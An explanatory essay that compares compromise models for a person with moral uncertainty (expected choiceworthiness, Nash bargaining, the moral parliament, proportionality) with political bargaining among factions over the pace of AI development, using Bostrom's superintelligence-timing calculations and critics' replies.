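# From One Person's Moral Uncertainty to Political Bargaining over the Pace of AI

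## What do an uncertain person and a divided public have in common?

Consider a person trying to decide how fast the world should develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). She thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, and some of those who die during a delay might have lived if the technology had come sooner. She also thinks that a superintelligence built in haste might kill everyone, which would rule out all future generations too. More time for safety research would lower that risk. She knows the relevant facts as well as anyone does, but she does not know how much the people who might live later should count against the people who will die while the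 world waits.

The same conflict can arise between two groups of people who have no doubts themselves. One group believes that people alive today come first, and wants AI soon. The other believes that the whole human future comes first, and wants a long delay. The public is then divided over the same question that troubled the uncertain person, and it will end up with a single pace of development, just as she will end up with a single decision.

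### Moral uncertainty and credence

The person has what philosophers call moral uncertainty, meaning that she does not know which moral theory is correct. This is different from not knowing the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate the difference with a government considering a tax on carbon emissions. Its members know exactly what the tax would do. It would make people alive now somewhat poorer and people in the future better off. They still do not know whether to introduce it, because they do not know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's, and more economic modelling would not help them.

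A credence is a person's degree of belief in a theory, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The person in the AI case might have a credence of 0.6 in the view that favours people alive today and 0.4 in the view that favours the whole human future. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that anyone's beliefs are so precise, and their argument does not depend on the exact values.

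In the carbon tax example, the government has several members, but they all share the same uncertainty, as if they were one person. A real cabinet might contain six ministers who are sure that present people come first and four who are sure that future people matter just as much. The figures 0.6 and 0.4 would describe this cabinet too, but as shares of ministers rather than degrees of belief.

### Two views about whose lives count

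On a person-affecting view, what matters morally is the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An early death is bad for the person who dies. But if a generation never exists, that is bad for nobody, so on this view its absence does not count against a policy. Human extinction would still be a catastrophe, because it would kill everyone alive.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet conceived, matter greatly in present choices. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that a good influence on the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is more demanding. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defines it as the view that the most important feature of our actions is their impact on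 the far future.

A rough calculation shows how the two views can conflict over AI. Suppose that a one-year delay would lower the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million in a year. Suppose also that superintelligence would have saved all of them, an assumption that favors speed. About 8 billion people are alive, so the lower risk of extinction saves 40 million of them in expectation (0.005 × 8 billion). If only people now alive count, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

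If later generations also count, and extinction would prevent the lives of 100 billion future people, the same half-point reduction in risk saves another 500 million lives in expectation, which makes the delay easily the better choice.

The numbers other than daily deaths and world population are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If a year's delay lowered the risk by a full percentage point, it would save 80 million living people in expectation, and a person-affecting view would favour delay too. If it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point, both views would favour speed. On these assumptions, the views lead to opposite choices when a year's delay reduces the risk by between about 0.06 and 0.8 of a percentage point. So whether two people agree about the pace of AI can depend on what they expect safety research to achieve as well as on their moral views.

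The calculation also counts every death equally, regardless of how many years each person stands to gain. Bostrom includes those years in his model of the timing question, which takes a person-affecting perspective. He contrasts this with what he calls the impersonal perspective, which includes all the future generations whose existence depends on what we do. From that perspective, he notes, even a very long delay can in theory be the best choice if it lowers the risk to humanity's survival.

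### What a bargaining problem is

Two groups that disagree about the pace of AI may look for terms that both can accept. Economists and game theorists call this a bargaining problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that in such a problem, two or more players would each gain from cooperation, relative to some status quo, but several agreements would make them all better off, so it is an open question which one, if any, they will reach.

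A description of a bargaining problem starts with the available options and how much each party values them. Suppose the options are fast development, a bounded pause (one that ends on a set date or when set conditions hold) and a long halt. The group that wants speed values them at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the group that wants delay values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. Written as pairs with the speed group's value first, these are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use these numbers in an abstract example about two moral theories that does not mention AI.

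Each group has its own scale, on which 0 is the worst of the three options and 1 is the best. A value of 0.7 means that the group would be equally content with the pause or a gamble with a 70% chance of its favourite option and a 30% chance of its least favourite. These values can't be used to compare how much the pause would please each group.

Some agreements are wasteful because another option would be better for both groups. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, one of which is that the work continues elsewhere, perhaps in less scrupulous hands. If such a pause were worth (0.5, 0.3), both groups would do better with the bounded pause. Tossing a coin between fast development and a long halt is also wasteful, since before the coin lands it is worth 0.5 to each group, compared with 0.7 for the bounded pause. The three original options are not wasteful. Moving from the bounded pause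 to fast development, for example, takes the speed group from 0.7 to 1 but the other group from 0.7 to 0. Economists call the set of such options, where no change can benefit one party without loss to another, the Pareto frontier.

The last element is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. It can determine whether a bargain is possible, even when the options and the groups' values stay the same. If failed talks would lead to a chaotic outcome worth (0, 0), both groups gain 0.7 from the bounded pause and have reason to accept it. If failed talks would instead leave companies free to carry on at nearly full speed, which is worth (0.8, 0.1), the delay group still gains from the pause, but the speed group loses by it and has no reason to sign. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has a stronger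 bargaining position.

When real parties negotiate, there is usually some fact about what would happen if talks failed, even if the parties dispute it. This outcome is called the disagreement point, and it is much less clear what it could be within one person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who treat moral theories as the players, accept that theories "bargain" only metaphorically and that there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They therefore look for a disagreement point that makes the model give satisfactory answers.

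### The parties to the dispute over AI

In the politics of AI, the players are factions, meaning real groups that act together in the dispute over its pace. There are four main kinds:

- Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, or with few legal limits on their pace.
- Pause advocates want to halt or slow frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable systems, for a time or until certain conditions hold.
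- AI laboratories are the companies that build those systems, such as Anthropic.
- States are the governments that can regulate or support the laboratories on their territory and that have to deal with other governments doing the same.

Some participants are very sure of their position. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom discusses, regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and they want nations to enforce a global ban. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The uncertain person, by contrast, gives each side's moral view substantial credence. Plenty of people in every faction are surely less certain, but she contrasts most sharply with two groups that have no doubts at all.

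Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient faces both dangers herself, weighs them and makes the final decision. No single person can do this for humanity. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, as Bostrom acknowledges, and different actors want different things.

### From the state to the person, and back

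Despite these differences, philosophers have found politics a useful guide to moral uncertainty. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that an uncertain person should act as if she had a parliament in her head, in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. They describe their approach as the "state writ small", reversing Plato's treatment of the state as the soul writ large. In the *Republic*, Socrates looks for justice in a city first, because he expects it to be easier to see in something bigger, and then applies what he finds to the individual soul.

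Real parliaments exist to balance competing interests and reconcile people whose basic values differ. Newberry and Ord argue that a person with divided moral beliefs faces a similar problem. A parliament also offers her an alternative to following whichever theory she currently finds most likely. Bostrom (2009) warned that following the most likely theory would lead to a "dangerous and unstable extremism" in *Moral uncertainty*, the blog post in which he first sketched the parliamentary model.

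The comparison also has a more technical benefit, which is that philosophers can draw on decades of results about voting. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking for a whole society, and MacAskill and colleagues show that moral uncertainty has the same formal structure. Moral theories take the place of people, and each theory's ranking of the options, from the one with the strongest moral reasons in its favour to the one with the weakest, takes the place of a person's preferences.

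All of this applies ideas from politics to one person's uncertainty. The question is whether the results can also be applied to politics. Suppose a good model shows that a person with equal credence in the two views should choose the bounded pause. We can then ask whether a public split evenly between those views should choose it, and whether it would. The first question is about what is fair or wise, while the second requires a prediction about how real groups behave. A model that is a good guide to one could be a poor guide to the other.

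The philosophers who built the models are not equally confident in the parallel between an uncertain person and a divided public. In 2009 Bostrom offered the parliament only as "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it exactly correct. Newberry and Ord are more hopeful, suggesting that a full account of the internal parliament may be about as hard to produce as a full account of ideal government. But two problems can be equally hard and still need different solutions. Newberry and Ord's delegates are also imaginary, so the two philosophers can stipulate that the delegates don't behave in ways that would cause trouble.

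Nobody can do that with a real faction. Its motives may include profit or power as well as a moral view. If its members have no doubts, they may lack the uncertain person's reason to compromise. Any bargain between factions needs some means of enforcement. Factions can lie about what they want and form coalitions to shut each other out. They can also move the outcome through votes, money, control of the technology or a good position if talks fail, and this leverage may bear no relation to how plausible their views are.

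## How do the compromise models for one uncertain person work?

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct could follow the one in which she has the highest credence, a rule called "my favourite theory". In an example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, then splits her credence in utilitarianism equally among ten varieties of it. Egoism is now her favourite theory, at 10% against 9% for each variety, so following the rule can lead her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. The rule also ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Philosophers have therefore looked for rules that give every theory some influence.

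### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known of these rules is maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. An option's choiceworthiness on a given moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. To apply MEC, a person averages each option's choiceworthiness over all the theories she takes seriously, weighting each theory by her credence in it, and picks the option with the highest average. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of MEC as their default but depart from it when no such average exists. Its main attraction is that it handles moral uncertainty the way standard decision theory handles uncertainty about facts.

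The earlier choice between fast development (1, 0), a bounded pause (0.7, 0.7) and a long halt (0, 1) can also face one person who is uncertain between two moral theories. Each pair of numbers now gives an option's choiceworthiness under the two theories. She has credence 0.6 in the first, which favours speed, and 0.4 in the second, which favours delay. Fast development then has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6, the long halt 0.4 and the bounded pause 0.7, so MEC recommends the pause.

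This calculation adds the two theories' numbers as if a point on one scale were worth a point on the other, which nothing in the example justifies. If a point on the delay theory's scale were worth ten on the speed theory's, the pause would score 3.22 and the long halt 4, so MEC would recommend the halt. There is no widely accepted way to determine the exchange rate, and Newberry and Ord note that philosophers still dispute whether one exists even in principle.

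One response is to stipulate how the theories' scales compare, for instance by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, as the scales from 0 to 1 do. But then an option that nobody would choose can change MEC's recommendation. Suppose the person's credence in the speed theory is 0.8, so that MEC recommends fast development. Now suppose there is a fourth option worth (-9, 0), which is worse than the pause on both theories. The speed theory's scale now runs from -9 to 1, so she has to shrink it by a factor of ten to keep the distances equal. MEC then recommends the long halt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by setting the scales using only the options on the Pareto frontier.

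The other standing objection to MEC, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that an extreme theory can dominate the decision even if the person thinks it almost certainly false. She might have a credence of only 0.01 in the delay theory, while one point on its scale is worth a thousand on the other theory's scale, perhaps because the delay theory counts all future generations. The long halt would then score 10, the pause about 7.7 and fast development 0.99.

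Not everyone thinks fanaticism is a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues reply that decision theory has the same feature when the uncertainty is about facts, since a tiny chance of a huge benefit can outweigh a modest benefit that is certain. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, answers with two cases. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, she can save one life or convert someone to a religion that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which a conversion is worth a billion lives. To Plant, choosing the conversion looks like a mistake, but taking the gamble in the first case does not. The billion lives would certainly have value if saved, whereas the conversion very probably has none, and MEC does not account for this difference.

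### The Nash bargaining model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take a different approach, in which the moral theories bargain with each other. They borrow a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between people. With two theories, the person calculates this product for every option and chooses the option for which it is highest:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the option's choiceworthiness on the first theory, d₁ is the disagreement point's value on that theory, and p₁ is her credence in the theory. Each bracket measures how much better the option is than the disagreement point on one theory. The exponent is that theory's bargaining weight, which determines how much the rule favours it. Each additional theory adds another bracket to the product. The result is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, called asymmetric because the weights can differ.

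The options include lotteries, such as the coin toss between fast development and a long halt, which is worth (0.5, 0.5). The model therefore requires every theory to rank gambles by expected value, which rules out theories that rank them only by their worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a little awkward, because someone might have some credence in such a theory, but MEC requires the same assumption.

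With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is 0.7 for the bounded pause, 0.5 for the coin toss and 0 for fast development. Fast development scores 0 because the delay theory gains nothing from it, and a zero gain for one theory makes the product zero however large the other theory's gain is. This is the main reason the model tends to favour compromises.

The model needs no exchange rate between theories, and a theory cannot dominate the decision just because it uses larger numbers. If the delay theory has a credence of 0.4, multiplying its scale by ten multiplies the product for every option by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Adding a constant to a theory's scale doesn't change the ranking either, because it raises u and d equally and leaves u − d unchanged.

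Splitting a theory into copies doesn't change the result either. If the person realises that her 0.4 credence in the delay theory is 0.2 in each of two versions that agree about everything, the product contains x^0.2 × x^0.2, which equals the original x^0.4. The ten varieties of utilitarianism that caused problems for "my favourite theory" would together count for exactly as much as one.

Choosing the highest product is equivalent to choosing the highest credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. MEC averages the values themselves, so a point counts the same whether a theory already has most of what it could get or almost nothing. On a logarithmic scale, a theory's first gains count much more than its later ones.

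### Choosing the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to stipulate the disagreement point, and they consider several candidates:

- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the value of its worst available option. In the three-option example this is (0, 0).
- The random dictator point is a lottery in which each theory has a chance, equal to the person's credence in it, of getting its favourite option. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2 it is worth (0.8, 0.2).
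- An external point comes from outside the set of options and their values. It might be whatever would happen if the person did nothing, or the option that is best on non-moral grounds.

The result depends on which options the anti-utopia point covers. If it covers every option, even those that nobody would choose, the extra option worth (-9, 0) causes the same kind of problem as it did for MEC. The disagreement point falls to (-9, 0), and at a credence of 0.8 in the speed theory, the Nash solution becomes a lottery with a 90% chance of a long halt. Restricting the anti-utopia point to the Pareto frontier avoids this.

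Some disagreement points even bring fanaticism back. Suppose that fast development and a long halt are the only options, that the person has 0.99 credence in the speed theory, and that disagreement is worth -200 on the speed theory and 0 on the delay theory. The Nash solution is then the long halt. On the speed theory, both options improve on disagreement by nearly the same amount, 201 for fast development and 200 for the halt. On the delay theory, the halt improves on disagreement by 1 and fast development doesn't improve on it at all. This difference determines the solution despite the delay theory's tiny weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out the general condition for such cases and find it unclear whether real decisions ever meet it.

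### The three options at different credences

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the bounded pause beats every other option, including all the lotteries, for any credence in the speed theory from 0.3 to 0.7. The upper limit comes from comparing the pause with a lottery that gives a 99% chance of the pause and a 1% chance of fast development. Under the lottery, the speed theory's value is 0.003 higher and the delay theory's is 0.007 lower. Both theories value the pause at 0.7, so these changes are a rise of about 0.43% and a fall of 1%. Weighted by the credences, the rise outweighs the fall only if the credence in the speed theory is above 0.7.

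Beyond that limit, the Nash solution is a lottery. At a credence of 0.8, it gives fast development a one-third chance and the pause a two-thirds chance, which is worth 0.8 to the theory that favors fast development and 0.47 to the other. On the same scales, MEC picks fast development, which scores 0.8 against the lottery's 0.73. At credences between 0.3 and 0.7, both rules recommend the pause. They disagree only when one theory is clearly more plausible. MEC then leaves the less plausible theory with nothing, whereas the Nash solution reduces its share gradually.

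All of these results change with a different disagreement point. With the random dictator point, the pause wins only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. At a credence of 0.8, the lottery gives fast development a 64% chance and is worth (0.89, 0.25).

The labels on the options are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a bounded pause would be worth on either moral view. The range of credences for which the pause wins depends on how good a compromise it is. If the pause were worth 0.55 on each theory, and the disagreement point were still (0, 0), it would win only for credences from 0.45 to 0.55. If it were worth less than 0.5 on each, tossing a coin between the extremes would be better on both theories.

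The lotteries are one reason to doubt the model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor, James, who is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with helping animals. Many people in his position want to divide their money between the two causes. If the value of each cause is proportional to the money spent on it, the Nash solution allows this, but tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner counts as equally good. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin. Someone who hopes for a moderate pace of AI development might likewise be less happy with a lottery that carries a one-in-three chance of the fastest pace.

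### One decision or several?

The Nash solution can also depend on how a person divides up her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the best act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and in common-sense morality. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters far more. On the common-sense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but it is the killing that matters far more. Each pair gives the utilitarian value first:

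| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, -10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (-9, -9) | (-10, 10) |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision with four options, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best outcome on both theories. If she instead makes the two choices separately, the theories rank the options in each choice in opposite ways, and with equal credences the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each time. The two tosses give every outcome in the table a one-in-four chance, for an average of (0, 0), which is nine points worse on each theory than the result of the single decision.

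This is called the problem of small worlds. Jenny could avoid it by treating every choice she will ever make as a single decision, but no one can do that. A usable rule should give roughly the same answer however she groups her choices, and the Nash solution fails this test. MEC passes it here if a point is worth the same on both theories. Letting two die scores 4.5 against -4.5 for killing one, and reducing extinction risk beats helping the homeless by the same margin. Jenny therefore makes the same choices whether she takes the two decisions separately or together.

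In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the model inferior to at least one version of MEC because of the small-world problem and the model's treatment of coin tosses. In the version published in 2024, they leave open which approach is better.

### Voting in the moral parliament

The moral parliament uses votes as well as bargaining. Newberry and Ord consider several voting systems and tentatively prefer one called proportional chances voting, which works as follows:

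1. The person appoints the delegates. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a parliament of 100 has 60 delegates for speed and 40 for delay.
2. She puts a motion before them with a set of options, using common sense to decide which options and how broad a decision to include.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on this motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
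4. Each delegate votes for one option.
5. The delegates believe that a lottery will now decide, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.
6. In fact there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

Steps 5 and 6 each solve a problem. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the 60 speed delegates could vote for fast development and ignore the other 40. The supposed lottery gives them a reason to negotiate. Without a deal, they expect a 60% chance of fast development and a 40% chance of a long halt, worth (0.6, 0.4). If all 100 vote for the bounded pause, they expect (0.7, 0.7), which is better for both groups. But a real lottery could select an option that almost no delegate supports, so Newberry and Ord let the option with the most votes win.

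Newberry and Ord stipulate that their imaginary delegates never discover the deception, though members of a real parliament soon would. They add in a note that a similar approach could deal with the incentive to misrepresent preferences, which nearly all voting systems create.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs, 10 care about all animals including clams, and 20 believe that eating pork is always forbidden. Under "My favourite theory", she would order the pie. Newberry and Ord think that the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

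This is an informed guess, since they don't specify how the delegates bargain. The gap matters more when one theory has a large majority. With 80 speed delegates and 20 delay delegates, no deal is worth 0.8 to the speed delegates and 0.2 to the delay delegates, and the speed delegates would lose by agreeing to an outright pause. Both groups would gain from a deal in which 60 delegates vote for fast development and 40 for the pause, worth (0.88, 0.28) in their eyes. Both would also gain from a 45–55 split, worth about (0.84, 0.39). But in the actual count, the first deal leads to fast development and the second to the pause. Under the first deal, the delay delegates thought they had won a 40% chance of a pause, but the person does what she would have done without negotiation.

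Newberry and Ord themselves see a larger theoretical defect in the parliament, which is that its preferences can form a cycle. For example, three theories with equal credence might rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates would then prefer A to B, two thirds would prefer B to C, and two thirds would prefer C to A. Taking decisions one by one can therefore lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Taking the decisions together reduces the problem but makes the parliament's verdict much harder to work out, as with Jenny's choices. Newberry and Ord suspect that a defect of this sort is almost unavoidable in any approach that avoids fanaticism.

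### Bargaining with a share of the resources

A person giving money away can divide it among causes favored by different moral theories. In one of Plant's cases, a donor has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view. The priority is preventing threats to humanity's survival, such as unsafe AI, on the first theory and helping people in poverty on the second. Many people feel that such a donor should divide the money. Under MEC, she would give all of it to preventing extinction, even if her credence in total utilitarianism were only 1%, because on that theory preventing extinction does hundreds of times more good with the same money than helping people in poverty.

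Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, build a model around the intuition that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They call this Proportionality. In the model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of her money equal to her credence in it. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. Their disagreement point, the outcome if they make no contract, is that each spends its share separately. Proportionality is therefore the default, and the person departs from it only when a contract would be better according to every theory involved.

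In one example, a donor named Jane has equal credence in a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is wrong. If the theories' representatives act separately, the first pays for fertility treatment and the second for contraception, and their efforts cancel out. Preventing malaria also has some value on both theories, though less than fertility treatment has on the first or contraception on the second. Kaczmarek and colleagues set the value of the separate spending at 0 on each theory and the value of giving everything to malaria prevention at 3 on each, so the representatives choose malaria prevention.

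To select among possible contracts, Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original rule, which gives every party the same weight. Credences affect the outcome only through the shares that the representatives start with. Nash proved that his rule is the only one to satisfy four conditions:

- Stretching a party's scale makes no difference.
- No other option is better for one party and at least as good for all the rest.
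- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won does not change the result.

The last condition is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the objection that a party's best available option might affect what it can reasonably aspire to, even if nobody chooses that option.

The world can have only one pace of AI development, so the pace can't be divided among theories as money can. For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket for the right to decide, with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. With equal credences in the three-option example, they would agree on the bounded pause because it is worth 0.7 to each, while the draw has an expected value of 0.5 to each. At a credence of 0.8 in the speed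 theory, they would agree on a lottery with a 52% chance of fast development and a 48% chance of the pause.

Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether the person should let chance decide after the bargaining. Suppose she is 90% sure that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. A 10% chance of pushing him seems plausible to one of the three philosophers and "wildly unattractive" to another. They therefore offer a second version, in which she does whatever has the highest probability after the bargaining. That would spare the man on the footpath, but it would also turn the 52% chance of fast development into a certainty, much as counting votes can in the moral parliament.

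They answer the small-world problem by treating a person's options as the plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, so she should, but she can't plan her whole life in one sitting. This gives a reason to limit how much one decision covers, but the exact limit depends on what it means to be able to decide on something, which they leave for others to define.

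Plant raises a further difficulty in his earlier essay. The representatives do not share the person's reason to seek the truth. People often study ethics to find out what they ought to do, but a representative who is already certain of a theory has nothing to learn, and will oppose any study that seems likely to reduce the person's credence in it.

### What the models stipulate

The philosophers who developed these bargaining and voting models settle several matters by assumption:

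- Each theory's influence comes from the person's credence in it, whether as an exponent, a number of delegates or a share of resources.
- The modeller decides what the parties should expect if they fail to agree.
- Each representative is certain of one moral theory and wants nothing except what is best on that theory.
- The person knows how each theory values the options, so no representative can gain by misstating it.
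- One person carries out whatever the representatives agree, so none of them can break a deal.

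## Do the AI factions stand for moral theories?

In the internal models, each delegate or representative stands for one moral theory. They all share the factual beliefs of the one person they belong to, so any disagreement between them must be moral. To apply these models to the dispute over AI, we would have to assume that the factions agree about what AI is likely to do and disagree only about what matters.

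### How one moral view can favour haste or delay

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence holds the moral view fixed and varies the facts. He counts only how long and how well people now alive can expect to live. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

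(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. At a 90% chance of extinction, people would still live 140 more years on average, instead of 40. The threshold depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also launch later. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, which makes the best delay

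t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. For a risk today of 50%, it gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
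|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

People gain little by waiting when safety work barely helps, and they don't need to wait long when it helps a great deal. In the 10% case, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then raise the chance of surviving the launch from 81.4% to 83.2%, a relative gain of 2.3%, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year.

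The starting risk matters just as much. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, someone who puts today's risk at 20% should want a delay of eight months, and someone who puts it at 5% should want none. Both could hold the same moral view as the person who wants to wait nine years.

When Bostrom then assumes that people value each future year of life 3% less for every year they wait for it, the best delay in the 50% and 10% case rises to 11.3 years, because the centuries that superintelligence might add now count for less. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. The best delay is longer if each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, or if effective anti-ageing treatments seem likely to arrive without superintelligence. It is shorter if AI systems just below superintelligence make the world more dangerous, for example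 by helping people to build biological weapons.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them have less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the launch forward.

Bostrom's death rate before launch is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 2.5% means 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. With 0.8% in the formula, the best delay in the 50% and 10% case is nearly 20 years. This overcorrects, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be well above nine years.

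In the basic model, safety work is also equally productive at all times, which Bostrom thinks is unlikely. Researchers have to study weaker systems until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. He expects the risk to fall very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then more slowly. A pause once AGI exists would achieve more than a pause of the same length today.

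In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Neither side of the political dispute would fully accept this plan, since accelerationists would object to the pause and pause advocates to the rush before it. Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

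### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström objects to the moral premise of Bostrom's paper and to how Bostrom uses it. Bostrom says he leaves the impersonal perspective for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as the mere output of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study the paper's perspective first, when there may not be time to study the impersonal one.

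Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being and largely ignores their other preferences. He is alive and cares about future generations, but the model gives that preference no weight. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept a risk of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

In online replies to readers, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He suggested it might be one caucus in a moral parliament, and that working out what each caucus wants is useful in itself. He also argued that governments in practice act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. One critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

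If the paper describes what one caucus wants, its launch dates are only an opening position. Even a small concession to future generations can change them a lot. In Bostrom's basic model, with a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people now alive do best with a delay of 9.4 years. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait more than 19 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

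Häggström's last objection is about who should decide. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he says might be going too far. People could agree on the best launch date and still disagree about whether a company has the right to choose it. In the internal models, the question of who has the right to decide doesn't arise, because the decision-maker consults only her own theories.

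### Longtermists who want speed, and pauses for people now alive

Longtermists can favour speed too. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, which suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", already able to build technologies that might destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could increase the danger for a while but end the dangerous period sooner, making humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

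Bostrom also describes a model that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that builds up each year from other dangers. In this model, delay is worthwhile only while safety work improves humanity's chances faster than those other dangers reduce them. A longtermist who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could therefore want superintelligence soon.

The case for a pause doesn't have to count future generations either. For someone about as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares, who puts the chance at 99%, an immediate launch would leave people with an average of 14 years of life instead of 40, so it would also be the worse choice by Bostrom's simplest calculation. Häggström, who is 58, mentions his own prospects of living to 65.

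### What the factions want

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

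The letter asks for the means to slow down later and takes no position on slowing down now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and adds that people could sign it without agreeing about how large the risk is. That may help explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic could support it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement agreeing that the pace of development may need to be managed and an Anthropic statement welcoming the "broad agreement".

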